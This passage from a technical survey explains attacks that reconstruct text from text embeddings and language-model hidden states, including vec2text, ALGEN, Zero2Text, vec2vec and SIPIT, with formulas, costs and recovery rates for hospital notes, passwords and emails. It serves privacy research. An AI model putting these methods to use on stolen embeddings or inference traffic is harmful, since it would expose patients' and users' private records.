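The attack also takes little money or computing time. Embedding five million 70-token passages with ada-002 cost $35 at 2023 prices, and the slowest network took about two days to train on four graphics processors.

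### Longer texts

In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis and Langerak (2025) retested vec2text with the networks that Morris and colleagues had published. On GTR-base at 32 tokens, they recovered 94.0% of passages with beam search and 59.1% without it. On ada-002 with the longer passages, they recovered 8.1%. They could not check the 60.9% figure because Morris and colleagues never released the networks that produced it.

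Both groups also attacked ada-002 embeddings of texts from other collections, which vary in length.

| Texts | Average tokens | Token F1 (%), Morris and colleagues | BLEU, Morris and colleagues | BLEU, Seputis and Langerak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 15.7 | 98.6 | 95.5 | 95.1 |
| Tweets (Signal1M) | 23.7 | 92.5 | 80.7 | 57.7 |
| Wikipedia (Climate-Fever) | 73.4 | 82.6 | 44.9 | 54.8 |
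| Wikipedia (Natural Questions) | 94.7 | 72.7 | 32.7 | 14.7 |
| Biomedical abstracts (BioASQ) | 127.4 | 59.5 | 22.8 | 8.6 |
| News articles (TREC-News) | 128.0 | 51.5 | 14.5 | 7.9 |

In the original results, recovery falls steadily as texts get longer, and word order degrades before the words themselves do. The kind of text also changes from row to row, so length is not the only cause. Morris and colleagues got a BLEU score of 46.6 on another collection, HotpotQA, whose texts are as long as those from Natural Questions. Seputis and Langerak got lower scores on most collections. They suspect the original tests used networks with more training, and note that some of those tests had as few as 90 texts.

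An attack also does best on texts as long as those it trained on. The published ada-002 networks were trained on passages of up to 128 tokens. When Seputis and Langerak cut the test passages to 32 tokens, which ought to have made the task easier, exact recovery dropped from 8.1% to 4.8%. They have no clear explanation. The same networks did very well on Quora questions half that length, so brevity can't fully explain the drop. One possibility is that few of their training passages stopped mid-sentence.

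An embedding has room for a long text, despite the decline. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, so 128 tokens take about 1,900. An ada-002 embedding has 1,536 numbers, which hold about 49,000 bits at the usual 32 bits each. The encoder may use little of that space to record wording, but the size of the embedding sets no useful limit on how much text can be recovered. Morris and colleagues did not test texts longer than 128 tokens, although companies commonly embed much longer ones.

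A low rate of exact recovery can still expose many texts. On the 81-token passages, token F1 was 84%. If the attack got each token right 84% of the time, independently of the others, it would recover all 81 less than once in a million tries. It did so 8% of the time, so the errors are concentrated in some passages while others have none. Someone who stole a million such embeddings could expect to recover about 80,000 texts exactly, and could identify them because the similarity reaches 1 for an exact match.

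### Passwords

Most of the texts in these tests are ordinary prose, where a decoder trained on English can fill gaps by predicting likely words. This helps much less with passwords. Seputis and Langerak took 3,000 passwords from a list leaked in 2015 from the web host 000webhost, where "lamborghin1" is a typical entry. They embedded each password separately and attacked the embeddings without further training. From ada-002 embeddings, they recovered 36% of the passwords rated easy, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones, which averaged 11 tokens.

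They recovered no passwords from GTR-base, even though the attack on that encoder worked far better on 32-token prose. Seputis and Langerak suggest that its smaller training set may be the cause. The length of the training passages may also matter, because the GTR-base networks learned from passages cut to 32 tokens, while an easy password has three or four. Since the failure may come from how the attack was trained, it isn't evidence that passwords can't be recovered from GTR-base embeddings.

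In a real database, a password would more likely appear in the middle of a message than alone. The test doesn't show how much of the password an attacker could recover in that case.

### Commercial encoders

Elaasar and Lopes trained vec2text against text-embedding-3-small, a newer OpenAI encoder than ada-002, and against Mistral's mistral-embed, with GTR-base for comparison. They attacked 800 texts of each of five kinds, all 60 to 80 characters long. They allowed only five greedy rounds and, as before, ignored capitalization.

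| Texts | text-embedding-3-small (% exact) | mistral-embed (% exact) | GTR-base (% exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions and requests | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General questions and requests | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrases of the general ones | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short pieces of program code | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

These figures come from a weak version of the attack. A well-matched attack with beam search recovered 92% of 32-token passages from GTR-base embeddings, but this version recovers at most 15%. The networks were trained on web passages of up to 128 tokens, so the short test texts were probably also a poor match for them. An attack with more rounds and a wider search might well recover more from the commercial encoders' embeddings.

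It also isn't clear how much of the high score on health questions, 47.4%, came from the embedding. Elaasar and Lopes chose these texts by searching a public collection of prompts for words such as "symptom" and "doctor", and many of them may follow stock forms like "What are the symptoms of…". A decoder can complete such a question partly from patterns it learned in training. Li and colleagues measured how much their decoder could guess without an embedding, but Elaasar and Lopes ran no such test. Clinical notes are much less regular than these questions.

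The table shows that an outsider can invert commercial embeddings using the provider's ordinary paid service. Training the two networks took around 60 hours on five graphics processors for each commercial encoder. The table does not show that OpenAI's encoder inherently leaks the most of the three. Its embeddings are the longest, with 1,536 numbers, but the encoders also differ in their training, and each figure comes from a single training run of the attack.

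### Languages other than English

In *Against All Odds*, Chen, Biswas and colleagues (2024) adapted vec2text to other languages by replacing T5 with a version that Google had trained on about a hundred languages. They attacked the open encoder multilingual-e5 on texts of up to 32 tokens. They trained a separate attack for each of 12 languages, using 600,000 or a million texts per language.

With beam search, BLEU scores were highest for Kazakh (44.5) and Mongolian (43.6), and lower for German (31.4), Arabic (22.9) and Chinese (17.5). Japanese had the lowest score (8.6) of the languages on which training had worked. Chen and colleagues conclude that Cyrillic and Arabic scripts are especially vulnerable, but the comparison is shaky because the scores depend on how a program divides each language into words. By the paper's count, the average Japanese test text contained only three words, so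 one wrong word would spoil a third of the text. Japanese also scored higher than German on ROUGE, another measure of overlap (81.7 against 64.6), so its low BLEU score does not mean that its embeddings are safe.

The effect of adding a second language is easier to interpret, because the test texts stay the same. Training on Urdu and Arabic, which share a script, doubled the BLEU score for Urdu from 25.0 to 50.1. Training on Urdu and Turkish, which are unrelated and use different scripts, raised it only to 31.8. An attacker with little text in one language can therefore partly make up for the shortage with text in a related one. When trained on Punjabi alone, the corrector produced nothing usable, although the initial guesses had been among the best for any language. Adding Gujarati brought the BLEU score for Punjabi to 52.9, but adding unrelated Kazakh also brought it to 46.7, so much of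 the gain must have come from avoiding a failed training run rather than from similarity between the languages.

Chen and colleagues found that German, Hebrew and Chinese texts were easier to recover from the multilingual encoder than from single-language ones. For German, however, the single-language encoder was GTR-base, an English encoder. An earlier study by three of the same researchers found the opposite for English texts.

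An attacker also has to know or guess a text's language. When Chen and colleagues gave embeddings of Arabic text to an attack trained on German, it could produce a mostly coherent German sentence. They call this language confusion, and found that the script and other features of the two languages help predict the output language.

### Filling in all the words at once

Vec2text can need thousands of queries to invert one embedding, which costs money and might alert the provider. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) describes an attack that needs no queries once its network is trained. The network has about 78 million parameters, a third as many as each of the vec2text networks. It starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over eight passes, predicting the tokens at all positions together, and can use the words on both sides of a gap. The embedding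 guides the predictions by adjusting the scale of the signals inside each layer. The attacker needs the encoder only beforehand, to make the training pairs, and never embeds the result to check it. Other attacks need few such pairs or none.

On 32-token texts, Xiao got 81.3% of tokens right for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a recent open encoder from the Chinese company Alibaba, and between 75% and 79% for two other encoders. That is enough to show what most texts are about, but probably not to recover many of them perfectly. If errors fell at random, a 32-token text would be entirely correct about once in 750 tries, but errors tend to cluster, and Xiao's summary of the results gives no exact-match rate. The cosine similarity between the recovered and original texts was 0.87. Vec2text's first guesses had reached 0.91 on GTR-base, though similarities from different encoders are only roughly comparable.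 An attack that doesn't check its guesses takes fewer resources and is harder to detect, but so far it seems to recover only an approximate version of the text.

### When the secret is a name or a number

Exact match treats every error alike, so it can badly understate a leak. Morris and colleagues attacked GTR-base embeddings of hospital notes from MIMIC-III, a research database, using a version in which invented names replaced the real ones that had been removed. They cut each note to 32 tokens and kept only notes that contained a name. The attack recovered 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names, up from 11% of the names before any corrections. Most of the errors were in other parts of the notes, such as abbreviations and specialised medical terms. The 74% of notes that were not recovered exactly would therefore offer little protection to a patient who wants to hide a hospital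 stay, because the name is usually still exposed.

The other measures can instead overstate how much an attack recovers. Morris and colleagues describe an attack on a line from Wikipedia that gave a German artist's date and place of birth. After the second round the similarity was 0.99, but the day of birth and the town were both wrong. Token F1 would also have been high, since nearly all the other words were correct. Elaasar and Lopes reconstructed a question about early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults as one about its symptoms and treatment, which reveals the disease but not exactly what the person wanted to know.

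An attacker who has rebuilt most of a text could also search for a missing detail separately. Suppose the partner has rebuilt all of a note except the patient's date of birth. A century has about 36,500 dates, so the partner can put each one into the sentence, embed every version and keep the one closest to the stolen embedding, much as Zhu and colleagues compared candidate answers for the biographies. None of these studies ran that test on rebuilt texts, but it would take little compute and would work best on dates, doses and other details with few possible values.

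## Inverting embeddings with little or no access to the encoder

Vec2text learns from millions of texts paired with their embeddings, which the attacker gets by running or querying the encoder. A thief who copies the hospital's vector database may not be able to do either, because the encoder may be private or the thief may not know which one the hospital uses. Later attacks need only some leaked pairs, queries without any training beforehand, or a large set of embeddings.

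Most papers on these attacks report ROUGE-L. This measure finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the true text and the recovered text, with or without gaps, and compares its length with the lengths of the two texts. If the true text is "sharp pain in left arm", "sharp pain in right arm" shares four of five words in order and scores 80 out of 100. A score near 20 usually means the attack recovered something about the subject but little of the wording.

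### Imitating the encoder

Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, consider a leak that exposes a few thousand documents together with their embeddings. The attacker can't query the encoder, so it builds a surrogate, a model that imitates the encoder. The surrogate is a public encoder followed by an adapter, a small layer that converts its output into the form of the stolen embeddings. The attacker trains only the adapter, on batches of N leaked texts, to minimise

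MSE(E_P, E_S) + ‖Q_P − Q_S‖² / N²

Here E_P holds the real embeddings of the texts and E_S the surrogate's. MSE is the mean squared difference between them. Q_P and Q_S hold the corresponding cosine similarities between every pair of texts in the batch, so the second term trains the surrogate to match the real encoder's similarities. The attacker also trains a discriminator network to distinguish surrogate embeddings from real ones, and trains the surrogate to make them harder to distinguish. The attacker can then run any amount of its own text through the surrogate and train a decoder on the resulting embeddings.

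A decoder trained only on 8,000 leaked Wikipedia sentences and their embeddings from OpenAI's ada-002 scored 14 on ROUGE-L. Adding the surrogate raised this to 22. On news articles the score rose from 6 to 13. The choice of public encoder changed the similarity between recovered and original texts by less than two percentage points, so the attacker does not need to know which encoder it is imitating.

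The attack seemed to work far better on the opening sentences of hospital notes from MIMIC-III. With 4,000 leaked notes, it recovered 99% of patients' ages and 79% of diseases, while a decoder without the surrogate recovered 8% and 19%. The published examples match the originals almost word for word, with synonyms such as "woman" for "female" and "worsening" for "increasing". Huang and colleagues had enlarged the leaked set with reworded copies of its texts, so the attack may have done well because some test notes, or near-duplicates of them, were also in that set. If so, it would do much worse on notes that resemble nothing in the leak.

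### Translating from a few pairs

*ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) translates in the opposite direction, from the victim's embedding space into the attacker's. The attacker first trains a decoder to invert embeddings from its own encoder, using 150,000 public texts. Training takes three hours on one GPU and does not involve the victim's encoder. The attacker then needs only a matrix W that maps the victim's embeddings into the attacker's space.

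Suppose b texts have leaked with their embeddings. The matrix E_V has one row for each leaked embedding, and E_A has the attacker's own embeddings of the same texts. The attacker chooses W to minimise the total squared error

Σᵢ ‖e_A,i − e_V,i W‖²

where e_V,i and e_A,i are the rows for text i. The solution is

W = (E_VᵀE_V)⁻¹ E_VᵀE_A

To invert a stolen embedding e, the attacker computes eW and passes it to the decoder. If there are fewer pairs than dimensions, the inverse in the formula for W does not exist, and the attacker uses the pseudoinverse instead.

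| Leaked pairs | ROUGE-L, ada-002 | ROUGE-L, mT5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| 30 | 19.7 | 20.5 |
| 100 | 23.8 | 26.4 |
| 500 | 37.7 | 40.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.5 | 43.4 |

Random vectors scored 7.1. Embeddings from the attacker's own encoder, which need no translation, scored 54.2, so the attack with 1,000 pairs came fairly close to the limit set by its decoder.

Chen and colleagues also describe a single leaked pair as enough for a partly successful attack, but the algebra suggests otherwise. With one pair, the translation becomes

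eW = (e·e_V / ‖e_V‖²) e_A

so every stolen embedding turns into a multiple of the same vector, e_A. The decoder receives the embedding of the leaked text, scaled up or down, whatever the stolen text was about. This probably explains why the two encoders have exactly the same score, 9.27. It beats random vectors, but most likely because the decoder writes ordinary prose that shares common words with the original.

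Even with 1,000 pairs, the attack often misses the sensitive details. On ada-002 embeddings, its F1 score for names, places and similar items was only 22%. It reconstructed one advertisement for flights almost perfectly but replaced the Mexican city of Hermosillo with Las Vegas. The attack also did better when the decoder was trained on text similar to the target. On passages from web searches, ROUGE-L was 24 with a decoder trained on similar passages and 19 with one trained on general web text.

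### Querying without training first

An attacker who can query the encoder but has no leaked pairs of texts and embeddings can collect pairs during the attack. In *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a language model guesses the text one token at a time, and the attacker uses the encoder to steer it. Neither the language model nor the attacker's own encoder needs further training.

At each step, the language model proposes up to 1,000 varied candidates for the next token. The attacker embeds the resulting texts with its own encoder, estimates what the victim's encoder would produce for them, and sends only the most promising ones to the victim's encoder. It uses the replies to improve its estimates by ridge regression:

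W = (EᵀE + λI)⁻¹ EᵀẼ

E holds the attacker's embeddings of all the texts sent so far, Ẽ holds the victim's embeddings of the same texts, and I is the identity matrix. The number λ keeps the entries of W small, which prevents wild estimates when there are few pairs. The formula is close to ALGEN's, but here W translates from the attacker's space into the victim's. The attacker then scores each candidate by

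S = Z(y) + c · Z(cos(ê, e))

where y is the language model's logit for the token, ê is the estimated embedding of the text and e is the stolen embedding. Z puts the two quantities on a common scale. The weight c measures how accurately W has predicted the real embeddings, so the attacker relies more on similarity as its translation improves. It keeps the ten best partial texts and repeats the process for up to 32 tokens.

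This W has to be accurate only near one target, whereas ALGEN's has to work for the whole database. That helps when the attacker doesn't know what kind of text to expect. On embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, Zero2Text scored 26 on ROUGE-L for both web-search passages and biomedical papers. ALGEN scored 14 on each when its 1,000 pairs came from unrelated web text.

Kim and colleagues also report that Zero2Text's BLEU score was 6.4 times that of vec2text, but they trained vec2text on 1,000 pairs instead of the usual millions, so the comparison applies only to attackers with few pairs. When Elaasar and Lopes embedded short questions and requests with the same OpenAI encoder, a fully trained vec2text exactly recovered about a quarter of the general ones and nearly half of those about health. Zero2Text more often produces a paraphrase. For example, it correctly identified the subject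 of a passage about BACnet, a protocol for controlling building equipment, but described it in different words.

The attack needs about 2,180 queries for each embedding and starts over with the next one. Inverting a million embeddings would therefore take around two billion queries, so the method suits a thief who wants to read only a few chosen records.

### Translating without any pairs

Suppose the thief has only the hospital's embeddings and doesn't know which encoder produced them. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* presents vec2vec, a method for translating such embeddings into the space of an encoder that the thief can run. The thief needs to know only that the embeddings represent text and what language the text is in.

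Two encoders represent "sharp pain in left arm" with completely different numbers, but both should place it near "my arm hurts" and far from a tax form. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. The vec2vec researchers make a stronger conjecture about models trained on the same kind of data with the same objective. They propose that these models' representations share enough structure for someone to learn a translation between them without any pairs of embeddings of the same text. This is like aligning two unlabelled star charts, drawn at different angles, by the pattern of the stars.

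Vec2vec has an input adapter and an output adapter for each encoder, with a shared network between them. To translate an embedding x from encoder 1 to encoder 2, it computes

F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x)))

The input adapter A₁ and the shared network T map x into a latent space used for both encoders' embeddings. The output adapter B₂ then converts the result into an embedding like those of encoder 2. The reverse translation, F₂, uses adapters A₂ and B₁ instead.

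Without paired embeddings, training can't compare a translation with the correct answer, so it relies on indirect checks. Discriminators learn to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and the translator learns to produce embeddings that they misclassify. Other discriminators do the same in the latent space, which pushes embeddings from both encoders into the same region. This adversarial loss makes translations resemble real embeddings, but a translation can still represent the wrong text.

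The remaining terms of the loss therefore tie each translation to its source. Reconstruction requires B₁(T(A₁(x))) to be close to x, so the latent space has to retain the information in the embedding. Cycle consistency requires the same of F₂(F₁(x)), a translation to the other encoder's space and back. A translator could still satisfy both by swapping embeddings about arms with embeddings about taxes, then reversing the swap on the way back. The last term discourages this by penalising changes in the similarities between pairs of texts. For one pair of encoders, removing just this term, just cycle consistency or just the discriminators in the latent space cut the share of correct matches from 91% to zero.

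For the main test, the researchers trained vec2vec on a million embeddings per encoder, computed from different passages in one collection of questions and Wikipedia answers. They then translated embeddings of new passages and checked whether, among 8,192 real embeddings from the second encoder, the one nearest each translation came from the same passage. Across 20 combinations of five text encoders, the nearest embedding was the correct one 82% to 100% of the time. Three of the encoders descend from BERT, and their embeddings matched one another almost perfectly without translation. However, accuracy fell in the same range for encoders built on different base models, whose untranslated embeddings matched no better than chance.

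On hospital notes from MIMIC, accuracy for encoders with different base models fell to between 1% and 60%. Accuracy for translations from GTR to E5, for example, dropped from 84% to 1%, although the average cosine similarity between the translated and correct embeddings hardly changed. Hospital notes resemble one another, so a translated embedding can fall near those of similar notes without matching the correct one.

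The MIMIC test also gave the attacker an advantage, because its translators had been trained on a million Wikipedia embeddings from the victim's encoder. A thief who stole only hospital embeddings would have to train on those instead, and collect similar medical text to embed with a second encoder. The experiment did not test this case.

A thief may not need a million stolen embeddings. For one pair of encoders, vec2vec matched 81% of passages when trained on a million embeddings from the known encoder and 50,000 from the unknown one, but only 1% when the 50,000 was reduced to 10,000. Training is also unreliable. Only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy for a pair of encoders with different base models, compared with 14 of 15 for a related pair. A thief without true pairs would need another way to tell which runs had worked. Each full run took one to seven days on a graphics processor.

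The text recovered from translated embeddings was much less exact than one might expect from the matching scores. The researchers compared each translated hospital note with 2,673 disease descriptions and checked whether at least one of the ten closest was correct. At least one was correct for 9% to 36% of notes when the encoders had different base models, compared with 76% to 100% when the same encoder embedded both the notes and the descriptions. On tweets, the closest of 19 topics was correct 24% to 38% of the time, about as often as without translation.

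They also tried to reconstruct 50 emails from the energy company Enron, using an existing method in which a language model searches for text with a matching embedding. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each reconstruction leaked any information at all, and for some pairs of encoders it found leaks for 80% of the emails. One email about an expense report awaiting approval became a fragment about an "upcoming expense statement". The attack can reveal topics, some names and parts of the content, but the published examples do not reproduce whole emails.

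### A simpler translation

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaces the adversarial training with a search for a single linear map. The method assumes that two large collections of similar text contain roughly the same themes, even if they share no sentences.

The method divides each set of embeddings into 20 clusters and calculates how similar the cluster centres are to one another. It then looks for the pairing π of the two sets of clusters that maximises

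Σᵢⱼ S^A_ij S^B_π(i)π(j)

where S^A_ij is the similarity between centres i and j in the first space and S^B is the same for the second. If medicine is close to biology and far from football in both spaces, the right pairing preserves that pattern. The matched centres serve as landmarks. The method describes every embedding by its similarity to them, which makes embeddings from the two spaces comparable, and pairs each one with the average of its 50 nearest counterparts. From these approximate pairs it calculates a rotation, then improves it by repeatedly matching and fitting again. To reduce the effect of bad pairings, it combines landmarks from 30 separate rounds of clustering.

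On the same encoders and collection of text as vec2vec, the rotation matched between 96% and 100% of passages. It used about 26,000 embeddings from each encoder and took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. Results barely varied between repeated runs, though the match rate for one pair of encoders sometimes fell to about 90%. Dar measured only how well the embeddings matched and did not try to recover text, so these results don't show how much an attacker could read from hospital notes.

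### How universal is the geometry?

The evidence for convergence across models in general is weaker than these matching scores suggest. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that common measures of similarity between models rise with model size even when there is nothing to detect. For n pairs of independent random vectors with d_x and d_y dimensions, suitably scaled, the expected sum of the squared covariances is

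d_x d_y / (n − 1)

and not zero. Wider models can therefore look more alike by chance. Searching for the best match among many layers inflates the score further in deeper models.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing between the two sets of representations many times and counted only similarity above what shuffling produced. The apparent convergence in overall structure then largely disappeared. The same items were still neighbours across models, but the distances between them did not match. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) follows up by comparing neighbour relations and distances separately, at local and global scales.

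This criticism doesn't undermine the matching results for vec2vec. Width alone can't make the right passage come first among 8,192 most of the time, and Gröger and colleagues drew their evidence mainly from comparing vision models with language models. The results for mini-vec2vec also fit their conclusion, because neighbours matched better across encoders than exact positions did. After the rotation, the average cosine similarity between matching embeddings was only 0.49 to 0.71, partly because the method first removes what all embeddings in a space have in common, but the nearest embedding was almost always the right one.

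"Universal" is still too strong a word. When the vec2vec researchers included CLIP, an encoder trained on images and captions, the share of correct matches ranged from zero to 72%, depending on the other encoder and the direction of translation. The results are evidence that text encoders with similar training share a geometry, at least on Wikipedia text.

### Identifying the encoder from search results

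A thief who can identify the encoder and run a copy of it doesn't need an approximate translation. *Embedding Inference Attack* shows how to identify the encoder from the documents that a search service returns, without seeing their order, their similarity scores or any embeddings. The attack requires a copy of the documents, which the paper assumes are public, and a list of encoders that includes the right one.

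The attacker builds a copy of the service with each candidate encoder and sends the same query to all of them. It compares the documents S_v from the real service with the documents S_c from a copy using the Jaccard index:

J = |S_v ∩ S_c| / |S_v ∪ S_c|

The index is the number of documents that appear in both sets, divided by the number that appear in either. The attacker rules out any candidate encoder whose index is below 1. In a test with 13 encoders and three documents per search, 1,249 of 7,433 ordinary questions were each enough to identify the right encoder. All 11 strings of random letters also worked, probably because nothing leads different encoders to associate nonsense with the same documents. Most of these strings still worked when the service used a second model to reorder its results before returning them.

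The attack recovers no text, but it can identify an unknown encoder. An attacker who also has stolen embeddings and can run or query that encoder could then use vec2text to invert them.

The table lists what each method requires and what it recovered. The scores come from different texts, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. They are also for unaltered embeddings, and adding noise weakened both ALGEN and Zero2Text.

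| Method | Access required | What it recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate encoder | Stolen embeddings and 8,000 leaked pairs; no queries | Related text, with ROUGE-L of 10 to 22; far more on hospital notes, possibly because of overlap with the leak |
| ALGEN | Stolen embeddings and up to 1,000 leaked pairs; no queries | Much of the wording of similar text, with ROUGE-L of 38 to 46 at 1,000 pairs; little or nothing specific from one pair |
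| Zero2Text | One stolen embedding and about 2,180 queries | Paraphrases and some names, with ROUGE-L of 17 to 26 |
| vec2vec | At least tens of thousands of embeddings from an unknown encoder; no pairs or queries | Topics, some diseases and fragments of emails |
| mini-vec2vec | About 26,000 embeddings from an unknown encoder; no pairs or queries | Translated embeddings; text recovery untested |
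| *Embedding Inference Attack* | Queries to a search service, its documents and a list of candidate encoders; no embeddings | The identity of the encoder; no text |

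## Recovering a prompt from hidden states and caches

Most chatbots run on decoder-only models, which compute a hidden state for each token from that token and the ones before it. The first hidden state for "sharp pain in left arm" depends only on "sharp", the second only on "sharp pain", and so on. An attacker who has these hidden states can therefore settle the first token before trying the second. For five tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, that takes at most 160,000 guesses, compared with 3 × 10²² for every possible sequence. The attacker can't guess token by token from a pooled embedding, which combines all the tokens into one vector, or from BERT's hidden states, which each depend on the whole sentence.

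Hidden states leave the user's machine under split and collaborative inference. Hugging Face and Yandex built PETALS, a network for sharing spare graphics processors, and the open-source project LocalAI has added a similar feature. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* notes that an untrusted party may also receive hidden states to monitor a model's answers, because they are good indicators of whether the model is making something up. The paper tested inversion on models with up to 70 billion parameters and inputs of up to 4,112 tokens.

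### Working back through sixty layers

Qu and colleagues attacked Llama-65B, an 80-layer model from Meta, in a simulation where four participants each ran a quarter of the layers. The last participant received hidden states that had passed through 60 layers, and it knew the parameters of all 60 because the model is public.

The attacker first searches for input vectors v̂ that would produce the observed hidden states A. It minimises

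‖F(v̂) − A‖² + λ Σᵢ minₜ ‖v̂ᵢ − E(t)‖²

where F stands for the 60 layers and E(t) is the vector for token t in the model's table. The first term alone is not enough, because many vectors that correspond to no text produce almost the same hidden states. The second term keeps each v̂ᵢ close to the vector of some real token.

The attacker then chooses the tokens from left to right. At each position it takes the ten tokens closest to v̂ᵢ and the ten that a smaller language model ranks as most likely to come next. It appends each candidate to the tokens already chosen, runs the result through the 60 layers, and keeps the candidate whose hidden state best matches the observed one.

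On 150 airline reviews, this attack recovered 88.4% of tokens in their correct positions. The decoder from Li and colleagues, adapted to hidden states, recovered 22.8%. Leaving out the second term and rounding each vector to the nearest token gave 38.5%. Deeper layers were only slightly harder to invert, with accuracy falling from 93.2% after 16 layers to 87.5% after 64.

The attack recovered only 66% of names, places and similar items in full. In one published example, it reproduced most of a long review word for word but turned the flight number JP650 into "pp250" and lost part of the date. Nearly all the errors were in the first two sentences.

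Customers often adapt a public model with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. A participant then knows the public parameters but not the matrices added to other participants' layers. Qu and colleagues alternated between estimating the prompt and estimating the missing matrices. They still recovered 85.4% of prompt tokens from Guanaco-65B, a chatbot made by adapting Llama-65B with LoRA.

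An attacker who doesn't have the earlier layers can learn from examples to recover text from hidden states. In *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025), one attacker sends its own texts through the shared system, records the hidden states that reach its machine, and trains a model to map them back to tokens. The paper reports accuracy above 90% for two of the three attackers it considers and mostly above 50% for the most restricted one.

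### Testing one token at a time

Qu and colleagues pointed out that testing the whole vocabulary at every position would recover the prompt perfectly, but considered it too slow. In *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) made it fast enough by testing likely tokens first, using the model under attack to rank candidates by how well they continue the text recovered so far. The attack finds the right token after about 100 tries on average and recovers a 50-token prompt in around two minutes instead of many hours.

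The same prompt can produce slightly different hidden states on two machines, because computers round numbers at each step and graphics processors may add them in a different order each time. Thomas and colleagues therefore accept the first token whose hidden state is within a set distance of the observed one, rather than requiring an exact match.

They recovered at least 99.7% of 1,000 prompts exactly from the hidden states at each of six layers, between the 1st and the 26th, of Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The few failures mostly involved odd formatting or accidental repetitions such as "the price price was high", where the search stopped too early because a likelier but wrong token fell within the accepted distance. A full search would have avoided these errors.

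### Why different prompts give different states

Token-by-token matching depends on different tokens producing different hidden states. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that they almost surely do. Their theorem concerns the hidden state at the last position, r(s; θ), where s is the prompt and θ the model's parameters. After any finite number T of training steps, with probability one,

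s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ_T) ≠ r(s′; θ_T)

for all prompts that fit in the model's context window. A function with this property is called injective. The probability comes from the random parameters with which training begins.

The proof takes two different prompts and measures the squared distance between their last states:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide, meaning they share a last state, exactly when h(θ) = 0. Every part of the model is a real-analytic function, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. Sums, products and compositions of such functions are also real-analytic, so h is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which takes up no volume. If a model had two parameters and two prompts collided only where θ₁ = θ₂, the collisions would form a line in a plane, and a point chosen at random from the plane would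 have probability zero of landing on it.

To show that h isn't zero everywhere, the researchers need only one choice of parameters that gives the two prompts different last states. If the prompts have different last tokens or different lengths, the researchers choose parameters that reduce the last state to the last token's vector plus a vector for its position. Otherwise, they choose parameters that make the last position attend almost entirely to the first token where the prompts differ. So any given pair of prompts has probability zero of colliding at the start of training. Because only finitely many prompts fit in the context window, the probability that at least one pair collides is also zero.

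Training could still move the parameters onto the collision set. One step of gradient descent changes θ to

φ(θ) = θ − η∇L(θ)

where L is the loss and η the step size. The Jacobian determinant of φ measures how much the step expands or shrinks a small region of parameter space. It is also real-analytic and not zero everywhere, so it vanishes only on a set of measure zero. Everywhere else, a step can stretch or bend a small region but can't flatten it into something without volume. Parameters that started out spread over a volume therefore remain so after each step, and the collision set still has probability zero.

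The theorem assumes a decoder-only model with smooth components, initial parameters drawn from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, and training by gradient descent with batches of any size and step sizes between 0 and 1. The proof does not cover components with a sharp corner, such as the function max(0, x). Someone could also deliberately build a model with collisions, for example by giving two tokens the same vector.

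Rounding can also make different long prompts produce the same last hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, that state has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. Identifying a token from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits. Beyond about 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible states, so some prompts must share a state, even though the theorem rules this out for exact arithmetic.

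Such collisions seem extremely hard to find. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no matches in any model they tested. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision.

### SIPIT

Nikolaou and colleagues turned the theorem into an attack called SIPIT, which recovers a prompt from the hidden states at every position in one layer. Suppose the vocabulary contains only the letters "a", "b" and "c", and the prompt is "ab". The attacker runs "a", "b" and "c" through the model and compares each resulting state with the first observed state. Only "a" matches, so the attacker then runs "aa", "ab" and "ac" and compares their second states with the second observed state. Only "ab" matches, which completes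 the attack after at most six checks.

Recovering a prompt of T tokens takes at most T × |V| checks, where |V| is the vocabulary size. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a 20-token prompt takes at most 20 × 50,257 = 1,005,140 checks, although there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length.

SIPIT usually needs far fewer checks, because it uses gradients to decide which tokens to test first. It adjusts a trial input vector to move the resulting hidden state towards the observed one, then tests the tokens whose vectors are nearby. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Testing tokens in random order also recovered every prompt but took 3,890 seconds. Ten of the prompts were random strings of tokens, so the attack doesn't depend on predictable language.

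SIPIT also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which store each parameter at low precision to save memory. This took about two minutes per prompt for Mistral and nine for Llama. For both models, SIPIT tested only about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position.

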